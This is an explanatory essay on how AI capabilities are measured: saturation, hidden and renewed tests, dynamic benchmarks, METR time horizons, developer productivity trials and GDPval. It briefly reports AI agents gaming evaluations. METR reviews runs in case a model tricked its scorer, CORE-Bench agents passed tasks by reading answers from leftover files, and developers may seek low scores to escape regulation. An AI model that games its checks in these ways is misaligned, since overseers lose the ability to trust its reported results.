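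Benchmarks could correct this, but only if they aren't saturated. Suppose regulators had set a fixed threshold of 73% on GPQA Diamond, the score of OpenAI's o1. At first, only the best models would have reached it. By 2026, even GPT 5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model, scored 78%, so the threshold would have covered models far from the frontier.

A relative threshold has a different flaw because the number of models that qualify depends on the test. If a model qualifies by matching the leader, the two dozen models statistically tied with the leader on GPQA Diamond would all qualify, but perhaps only three would on a harder test. Replacing the test could therefore change a company's legal duties without any change to its model. The Commission can update the Act's benchmarks and thresholds through delegated acts, but Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. METR's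 experience with Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a single release can leave a test unable to put an upper limit on a model's ability.

A legal threshold also gives developers that want to avoid the extra duties a reason to seek low scores instead of the usual high ones, so regulators can't rely on them to choose the test setup that shows their models at their best. *AI Benchmarks*, a review of about 100 studies, concludes that benchmarking may be unable to give policymakers the assurances they need. This is a reason for regulators applying the AI Act to use several tests and other evidence, as the Act allows, rather than abandon capability tests and rely on training compute alone.

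### Importing another country's tests

Countries without strong testing institutions often use American benchmarks. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, an opinion piece for the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, Deshmukh (2026) argues that these countries import American priorities too. Deshmukh calls for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that a country's own institutions should be able to design and check tests that reflect its languages, laws and risks. According to Deshmukh, China also wants to build its own values into the open models it offers abroad.

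The complaint is strongest for tests of fairness and harm. Deshmukh cites Indian studies that found caste and religious stereotypes in language models, which Western fairness tests largely miss. A model could pass an American test of racial bias and still insult Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, and an Indian regulator that relied on the American score would miss the problem.

A benchmark's country of origin matters less for subjects with the same answers everywhere. All three mathematics tests in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 are based on American competitions, but the Chinese model scored at least 96% on each. The language of the questions can still matter, and a country may care more about crop diseases than competition mathematics.

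National tests can also serve national aims, as CAISI's narrative scores do. An Indian institute ordered to promote Indian AI would have the same conflict of interest as CAISI. India could avoid part of this conflict by having its own experts write the questions about caste and letting testers from several countries run them on Indian, Chinese and American models.

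## Hidden tests and tests that are renewed

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, so many testers keep their questions secret. Others replace them regularly, before the answers spread. Both methods reduce contamination, but neither guarantees that a test will continue to distinguish between the best models.

### Running a model without giving away the questions

Suppose the group behind the coding test writes 200 new questions and wants to keep them from AI developers. The writers work on computers that the group controls and agree not to publish or reuse the questions. One organisation, the keeper, then stores the questions and answers. The keeper can be the group itself, a company or a government agency.

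The keeper of a hidden test can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the developer doesn't receive the questions. But many leading models run only on servers that the developer or a partner controls, so the keeper has to send every question there. Two precautions make copying less likely but can't rule it out. The keeper can ask the developer to sign a contract against storing the questions or training on them, and it can use an account that the developer doesn't recognise, which makes the questions hard to pick out among millions of other requests.

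A model that can search the web may reveal a test question in its search terms or find the answer online. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes two countermeasures. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, models have no internet access. In FrontierCode 2.0, where models change real open-source software, a scanner checks the record of each attempt, and the model scores zero if it looked up the solution.

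Grading can also leak the answers. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to grade AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, by comparing each response with the official answer. Whoever runs the grading model could store the questions and answers unless the contract or the hosting prevents it. A simple checking program on the test keeper's own computer avoids this risk.

Each run of a hidden test exposes more information about it. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of FrontierCode's 132 tasks, so a developer that releases ten models a year may receive every task 30 times in that year. Developers can also use the published scores to see which changes to a model helped, which can lead to overfitting even if nobody copies a question.

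The keeper can check for such leaks by setting aside a random subset of the questions and rarely using it. If a model scores 85% on 1,000 regular questions and 79% on 1,000 rarely used ones, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

### Degrees of secrecy

Testers can hide all the questions, some of them, or only the answers.

| Design | Example | What outsiders can see |
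|---|---|---|
| Private test with example tasks | AA-Briefcase | A smaller example set |
| Private part of a public benchmark | AutomationBench, a test of office software | The public tasks and the testing code |
| Private test with a matching public sample | AA-Omniscience | Questions on which models score about the same as on the private ones |
| Hidden answers | CritPt, a physics test, in its first version | The questions but not the solutions |
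| Semi-private test | ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles | Nothing officially, though a few outside parties may have seen them |

Hiding only the answers lets outsiders look for unclear questions, but a developer can pay experts to solve the questions, as OpenAI could for the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers whose solutions were held out. A public sample shows outsiders what the hidden questions are like, but it gives developers something to practise on. A fully private test avoids both problems, though its scores are the hardest to check.

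### Four private benchmarks against 56 public ones

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, so they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from secrecy.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Imagine the best possible result for secrecy, in which none of the four private benchmarks was among those 29. If secrecy made no difference, the chance of this happening by luck would be

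(31/60) × (30/59) × (29/58) × (28/57) = 6.5%

Even a perfect record for the private tests would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold.

Comparing the average saturation index uses more of the data, but has a similar problem. If the index varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

0.35 × √(1/4 + 1/56) = 0.18

The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of secrecy only if secrecy lowered the index by at least about 0.5, half of its range. The finding is some evidence against a huge effect, but it can't show that private tests saturate as fast as public ones.

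### Why a secret test can still saturate

A test whose questions never leak avoids contamination, but it can still saturate as models get better. If every leading model learns to program well enough to solve 98% of the secret coding questions, the test can no longer separate them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that makes this precise. It is a version of the curve that CAISI used for single tasks, applied to a whole benchmark:

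score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Near a score of s, a small increase in ability raises the score by α × s(1 − s) per unit. Dividing the standard error of the score by this rate gives the standard error of the estimated ability:

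SE(C) = √(s(1 − s)/n) / (α × s(1 − s)) = 1/(α√(n × s(1 − s)))

The error in estimated ability is about 3.6 times as large at a score of 98% as at 50%, so the test needs almost 13 times as many questions to measure ability equally well. Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks from raising scores, but it can't keep scores near 50% as models improve.

A designer can make a test last longer by including questions of very different difficulty. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that the test then has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier unless the designer adds more.

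Keeping a test's questions secret can still delay saturation by preventing memorised answers from inflating scores. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this benefit fades as developers learn what kinds of questions the test contains and train models for them.

### New questions and generated variants

LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming problems first appeared, so testers can limit a model's score to problems published after its training cutoff. LiveBench regularly adds new questions. Testing on questions newer than the model's training data rules out memorised answers, although the model may have practised similar questions.

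Using only new questions makes the test smaller. If 150 of 1,000 questions are newer than a model's cutoff, the standard error of an 80% score rises from 1.3 to 3.3 points. To compare two models on the same clean questions, testers have to use the later of the two cutoffs, which may leave even fewer questions.

New questions don't prevent saturation if they are no harder than the old ones, because D stays the same while C rises. Akhtar and colleagues rate both LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as highly saturated, and conclude that regularly renewed tests can saturate too. LiveCodeBench's rating depends on the reduced question count they used. With all 1,000 questions, its first- and fifth-ranked models were still barely distinguishable. LiveBench scores had stagnated well below the maximum, and another update with the same kind of questions might not have helped.

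Testers can also have a program generate variants. For the meetings question, it could change the hours or require that touching meetings stay separate. Variants are easy to produce, but a model that learns the general method may solve them all. Akhtar and colleagues found that the 14 benchmarks with templated questions did not last significantly longer than the other 46. That result is weak evidence about contamination, because it reflects how similar the questions are to one another, not whether testers generate fresh ones for each run.

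A third option is to remove the questions that have become too easy. CritPt's second version has 70 physics problems, but Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 because it dropped the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in five out of five attempts. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on these 40 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 69%. If both still solve the 30 dropped problems, they would score about 84% and 82% on the full set.

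The shorter test makes the gap look larger, but it doesn't separate the two models any better. They still differ by about one question, and luck affects the result on the remaining 40 questions as much as it did on all 70. Dropping easy questions saves money and makes room for harder ones, but the measurement improves only if harder ones are added.

### Questions that current models fail

Testers can collect questions that the best models get wrong before a test becomes too easy. On Dynabench, a platform for this purpose, people write questions to fool a current model. Questions that fool it go into a dataset, developers train a new model on that dataset, and people then try to fool the new model.

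In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove that this process can stall after three rounds. In their idealised version, each new model has an error rate of at most ε on the current dataset, and people can find every kind of question it gets wrong. The next dataset combines the original questions and each earlier model's failures in equal parts. At the end, the models answer by majority vote.

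The first three rounds help a great deal. Assume that the original dataset represents all the questions of interest. The first model fails on at most a share ε of them. Half of the second model's dataset consists of those failures, so the second model can get at most 2ε of them wrong without exceeding its own limit. Both models therefore fail together on at most ε × 2ε, or 2ε², of all questions. By the same reasoning, the third model shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second. The majority is wrong only if at least two models are, so its error is at most

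2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, the error falls from 1% to 0.11% or less.

Each further round makes every old batch of failures a smaller part of the dataset. If there are 20 equal parts and ε is 5%, a new model can get an entire old batch wrong and still meet its target. Later models can therefore fail on examples that earlier ones got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds there are. They also describe a more complicated design that reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it needs nine rounds of human work.

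To see whether this happens outside the worst case, they simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle, but the error still levelled off above zero.

Results with human question writers are less discouraging. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes 20 rounds of collection using Dynabench's software. Workers fooled the updated models less and less often. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because performance on their validation questions had begun to saturate, though this slowdown came well after round three.

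The theorem also assumes that ε stays fixed. If better training methods lower it from 5% to 1%, ε² becomes 25 times smaller, so progress can resume. The theorem concerns whether the process produces better models. A dataset that no longer leads to better models may still be useful for distinguishing existing ones.

Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem for a test of this kind. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have keys that reject every correct answer. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions fails 9.5% of the candidates through its own mistakes and another 5% because of the keys. About a third of the failures that testers collect are then faulty questions. If the model solves 99% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 84%. Testers therefore have to check answer keys more carefully as models improve. Shirali and colleagues prove a related result, that randomly labelled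 examples can come to make up a large part of the dataset.

The choice of which model the questions must fool also affects neutrality. If Models A and B each solve 80% of the candidate questions and their mistakes are unrelated, A will score zero and B will score 80% on a test made from the questions A failed. Testers can reduce this bias by collecting failures from several companies' models, or by removing only the questions that all of them solve, as Artificial Analysis did with CritPt.

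### Putting different editions on one scale

Renewed tests make it hard to follow progress, because 79% on a new edition may be a better result than 82% on an old one. Testers can solve this problem if some models have taken both editions. Solving the formula above for ability gives

C − D = (1/α) × ln(s/(1 − s))

Suppose α is 1 for two editions of the coding test. Model A scores 82% on the first edition and Model B scores 79% on the second. A third model, M, takes both and scores 70% and 60%. M's ability is the same each time, so the difference in its scores shows how much harder the second edition is:

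ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

A's ability is ln(0.82/0.18), or 1.52, above the difficulty of the first edition. B's ability is ln(0.79/0.21), or 1.32, above the difficulty of the second edition, which puts it 1.77 above the difficulty of the first. B therefore has the higher ability and should score about 85% on the first edition.

One linking model isn't enough, though. With 200 questions in each edition, B's lead of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.33, much of it from chance variation in M's two scores. A leak can also distort the link. If M had memorised some answers to the first edition and could have solved only 60% of it without having memorised them, the two editions would be equally hard and A would be ahead.

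Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to many benchmarks at once. They estimate every C, D and α together by choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. To make sure the benchmarks overlap, they leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The data determine only differences in ability, so researchers must choose where the scale starts and how large its units are. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the test of paired sentences, to 0 and its slope to 1. For its public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and GPT-5 to 150. The scale has no maximum, so it can still be used after any single benchmark saturates.

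A single number can't show that a model is good at one thing and bad at another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

Google DeepMind paid for the paper, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product. The index's code is public, so outsiders can change the set of benchmarks and see whether one company's models rise or fall, though they still have to trust the benchmark scores it uses.

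### Trusting the keeper

Anyone can look for mistakes in public questions, which is how outsiders were able to audit SWE-bench Pro and find tests that were too lenient. If the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust the benchmark's keeper to have written them fairly, marked the answers correctly and given every developer the same access. With FrontierMath, about 18 months passed before Epoch AI announced the errors that its own review had found.

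Benchmarks can shift to hidden tests quickly. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the held-out share of its Intelligence Index from 20% to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. On October 27, it raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%.

Artificial Analysis created AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up half of this private share. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, made FrontierCode, which counts for 15% of the whole index. CritPt counts for 10%, and AutomationBench, from the business-software company Zapier, counts for 5%. Readers have to trust Artificial Analysis to hold many of the questions and mark the answers, even though it sells services to the AI developers it ranks.

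The new index also shows how hard it is for outsiders to interpret such a change. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. This could mean that open-weight developers had overfitted to public tests and that private ones exposed them. But the published scores point to another explanation. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, is 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on HLE-Diamond, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both tests are public. With weights of 10% and 15%, they contribute

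0.10 × 31 + 0.15 × 25 = 6.9 points

to the 12-point gap. CritPt's private problems contribute only 1.6. The choice of harder tests and different subjects therefore probably matters at least as much as secrecy, although Terminal-Bench-Science is so new that its answers have had little time to spread.

The keeper of a hidden test can let outsiders inspect part of its work without releasing the whole test. Artificial Analysis published a sample of AA-Omniscience questions and adjusted it so that models score about the same on it as on the private set. Outsiders can run a model on the sample to check whether its published score is plausible, but they can't use the sample to estimate how many private questions are faulty, because Artificial Analysis didn't draw it at random.

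Outsiders could estimate a private test's error rate by checking a random sample of its questions. If 10% of 1,000 questions have wrong answers, a sample of 50 would contain about five of them, and the estimated error rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The keeper would have to replace those 50 questions, but the other 950 would stay secret. Someone other than the keeper should draw the sample.

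Organizations that hide their tests and also renew them can publish each edition after retiring it. Before they first use an edition, they can post a digital fingerprint of its questions and answers, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders can then confirm that the published edition is the one the models took, and grade it again. Buyers will already have acted on the scores by then, but organizations that expect to publish the questions have a stronger reason to check them before using them.

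## Measuring long tasks and real work

Testers can also change the tasks themselves. The old approach, which Epoch AI considers obsolete, was to use short, text-only, easily graded tasks that experts still did better than AI. Giving up any of these four features has its own drawback.

| Part given up | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to the steps in an IKEA manual | A low score may only mean that the model misread a picture |
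| Short tasks | Writing a complete C compiler | Weeks of skilled work to find out how long people take |
| Easy grading | Writing an article good enough to publish | Expert graders, who may disagree |
| Experts do better | Unsolved problems in mathematics | No human result to compare with |

Tests based on pictures take the least work to build, and one person can make one in a week. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models where the manual first used each one. The best models scored about 40%, while people seemed to need well under half an hour to do the task. Models' visual reasoning is improving quickly, so such a test may not stay difficult for long.

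Making a task longer doesn't help prevent saturation if the extra length is only more text to read. GraphWalks fills a model's input with data and tests whether the model can keep track of it. Earlier models scored below 40%, but Claude Mythos scored 80%.

Benchmark makers can reduce the cost of grading by using judges who already grade human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with law reviews and short-story competitions.

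### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure long tasks. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* described the benchmark as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and timing them. They have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

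METR then runs the model six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Staff review suspicious runs in case the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

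t = 2^(α/β)

Suppose t is in minutes, α is 4.74 and β is 0.6. The horizon is then about four hours, which means the model has only a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task and is far from reliable at that length. The same curve gives it a 77% chance on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 16-hour task. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is ln 4 and the task length is 48 minutes.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

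### Twenty-seven hours, and why the next figure will be harder to get

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, a little more than a threefold increase per year (METR, 2026).

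In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is close to her original forecast, but the comparison is rough because it uses a new set of tasks.

The best models had largely mastered METR's old tasks, and the lengths of the longest tasks were uncertain. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. It later warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. At the pace of November 2026, time horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

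Tasks that require judgement are a separate difficulty because no program can score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks that METR included in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

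Models are still improving at such work. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from these labels. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

### Objections to the time horizon

Doubling the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It estimated each task's difficulty from how often models solved it, then compared that with how long people took. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore has to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3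 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This objection hardly affects the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also measured ability directly, without using how long people take, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's estimates. They don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that the relationship between length and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current set, so a flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes could appear again.

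The human times are uncertain too. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. METR's method leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

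An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow, but an error that grows with the length of the task would. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look shorter, relative to the easy ones, than they really are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* also objects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in the two-to-four-hour range came from only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, just as it could train on practice exercises for other benchmarks. The post doesn't show that any developer did this.

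#### Does the horizon carry over to real work?

The most important objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's data with results from inside OpenAI and Google. He extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

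Part of this gap probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's own November figure was at most 27 hours for a 50% chance of success, so the 80% horizon of the same public models must be shorter. The gap is also smaller when measured at a 50% success rate. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, still less than a tenth of METR's highest figure.

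METR agrees that the time horizon doesn't describe ordinary jobs. It compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelance contractors, and its tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

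The pace of progress may also vary. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mainly covered programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and use them for training. The evidence therefore supports rapid growth on well-specified software tasks, but it is much weaker for the claim that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

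In early 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up real work by randomly deciding, for each task, whether developers could use it. The 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the description of the trial from METR's paper.

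Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The interval is wide, but it excludes the 20% saving they perceived.

This result is consistent with the growing time horizons. METR's horizons compare a model working alone with someone new to the code, while the trial tested whether a model helped someone who knew the code well. A model can be better than a newcomer and still slow down an expert, who has to write the request, wait for the answer and correct it.

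#### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference.

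Both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case METR made them do those tasks without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three, for an average saving of 27.5%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks with the smaller saving, the trial will find a saving of 5%.

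The recorded times were also less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Pay was also lower, at $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have put off some participants.

METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering other designs, such as assigning the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding any but would no longer test their own work. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, but this would probably make even more people refuse to take part and would measure the effect less precisely.

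### GDPval and the value of professional work

Software is a small part of the economy. To cover more of the economy, OpenAI released GDPval in 2025, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI chose nine sectors that contribute heavily to American GDP, then selected occupations within them that account for a large share of wages and are done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

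Other professionals from the same occupation grade the results. They compare a model's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good. When the test was released, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the experts in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI published a test on which a competitor's model beat its own, which is some evidence that it had not designed the test to favour its products.

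The headline figure can make a model look better than the experts when it is worse, because it counts ties in the model's favour. If a model wins 30% of the comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45%, it "wins or ties" 55% of the time, but the experts win or tie 70% of the time.

Human graders also disagree. In GDPval, two experts gave the same verdict about 71% of the time. Testers can average out some of this disagreement by using several graders per task, but this costs more. GDPval's tasks also leave out much of what a professional does, because the model receives full instructions and delivers its work once, without a client who answers questions or asks for changes.

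### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids both leaked answers and human graders, at least at first. Its problems have no answer key when they enter the benchmark, and a verifier checks each proposed solution.

One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. A computer can easily check all 222,778 pairs of rows, but nobody had known how to construct such a grid.

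Epoch AI gives each model four attempts per problem, with programming tools, web search and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. It adds a solution to the benchmark's main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

A verifier makes it easy to check a solution, but people still have to decide which problems belong in the benchmark. The first problem AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* says Brian considered it "Moderately Interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

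By September 2026, Epoch AI had removed at least five problems. Two had verifiers that might have missed correct solutions, one might have had no counterexample small enough to check, and two were not important enough. These may all be good reasons, but if a benchmark's maker reconsiders a problem's importance after AI has solved it, readers can't tell whether the standard or the result has changed. The maker can avoid this by fixing the standard in advance and keeping solved problems in the record.

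People also have to decide whether humans or AI deserve credit for a solution. In August, Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, because the people who submitted the solution could not clearly separate their ideas from the AI's. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people had found with Claude. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in charts with only two categories, although its earlier rule counted them as human solutions.

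An open problem also stops being a clean test once someone publishes a solution, because the solution may be in later models' training data. Testers who want to compare models on that problem should run them all before a solution is published.

#### A fixed set with a fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) makes such comparisons easier. It contains 68 problems selected from 652 unsolved ones associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. Each of the five models tested worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the full set.

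GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving two of the 68 problems. Scores this low make it hard to tell models apart, much as scores near the ceiling of a saturated test do. If another model solved none, luck could easily explain the difference. The result still shows that at this price, the model could solve a few problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. It doesn't show how many the model could solve with a larger budget or with a mathematician's help.

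### What a saturated test can still measure

When accuracy saturates, researchers can measure other qualities on the same benchmark instead of writing harder tasks. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running their code. Researchers used it this way after the best agents had nearly reached its maximum score.

The researchers first found that agents could sometimes pass a task without doing the intended work. More capable agents had exposed shortcuts and other flaws in the benchmark that were hard to foresee when agents were weaker. For example, an agent might find a number in a leftover file instead of running the analysis that produces it. The researchers corrected the benchmark and released it as CORE-Bench v1.1. They also built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), a separate set of tasks unlike the original ones, to test whether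 the agents' skills carried over.

Even with accuracy saturated, the researchers could still use the corrected version to compare agents' efficiency and reliability. If two agents each reproduce 95% of papers, but one costs $1 per paper and the other $8, a laboratory has a good reason to prefer the first. The researchers could also compare models, and separately compare the software that runs them.

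Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose Agent A always reproduces the same nine of ten papers and always fails on the tenth, while Agent B has a 90% chance of reproducing each one. Both average 90%, but a scientist who learns which kind of paper Agent A fails on can reproduce those papers by hand. Agent B could fail on any paper, and its chance of reproducing all ten is only 35%.

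In a small randomised experiment, the researchers also measured how much agents helped people reproduce papers. People with an agent worked about twice as fast as those without one. The real effect was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent reached the time limit, and their recorded times leave out the extra time people would have needed to finish.

This result differs sharply from that of METR's first trial, but the tasks and tools also differed. Someone reproducing an unfamiliar paper has to install its software and learn how its code works, which an agent can often do quickly. The developers in METR's trial already knew their projects. An employer who wants to know whether AI will save time therefore needs a trial with tasks like their own and participants as experienced as their staff.

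### Are measures of real work more neutral?

A test of real work can be more relevant than a list of exam questions, but people still choose which work to include. GDPval uses GDP and wages to decide which sectors and occupations matter. That rule is transparent and easy to apply, but it leaves out unpaid care and most physical work, and it would produce a different list in another country. METR chose its November tasks to test abilities that could speed up AI research, because it worries about that possibility.

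The choice of human comparison matters just as much. Suppose a task takes a contractor four hours but takes one hour for an employee who knows the project. If this ratio held for every task, a 27-hour horizon measured against contractors would correspond to less than seven hours of the employee's work. Both figures would be correct, but a company that reported only the 27-hour figure would make the model look four times as capable.

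Scoring is also harder to keep unbiased when it can't be automated. METR's employees are well qualified to say whether an evaluation would be useful to METR, but other researchers might want something different. GDPval hides from graders which work came from AI, which prevents them from favouring one side on purpose. But this doesn't remove a shared preference for a certain style, and experienced graders may learn to recognise a model's writing.

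High costs limit who can check the results. If the tasks in METR's second developer trial took two hours on average, paying people $50 an hour to complete 800 of them would cost about $80,000, before other expenses. By the time another group had raised the money and finished the work, developers would be using newer models, and few universities can repeat such a study every few months.

Publishing the data lets outsiders check at least the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian were able to criticise METR's time horizons because METR had released its results, and so was ErnestScribbler. METR has also published the data from both developer trials, so outsiders can reanalyse them without hiring anyone. They still can't tell from the data which tasks the developers held back.

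Work inside AI companies is much harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

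Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning how to speed up their own work. METR was able to disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them, so readers know what is missing. But readers can't judge the evidence for themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second independent group with the same access could show whether other experts would reach the same conclusion.
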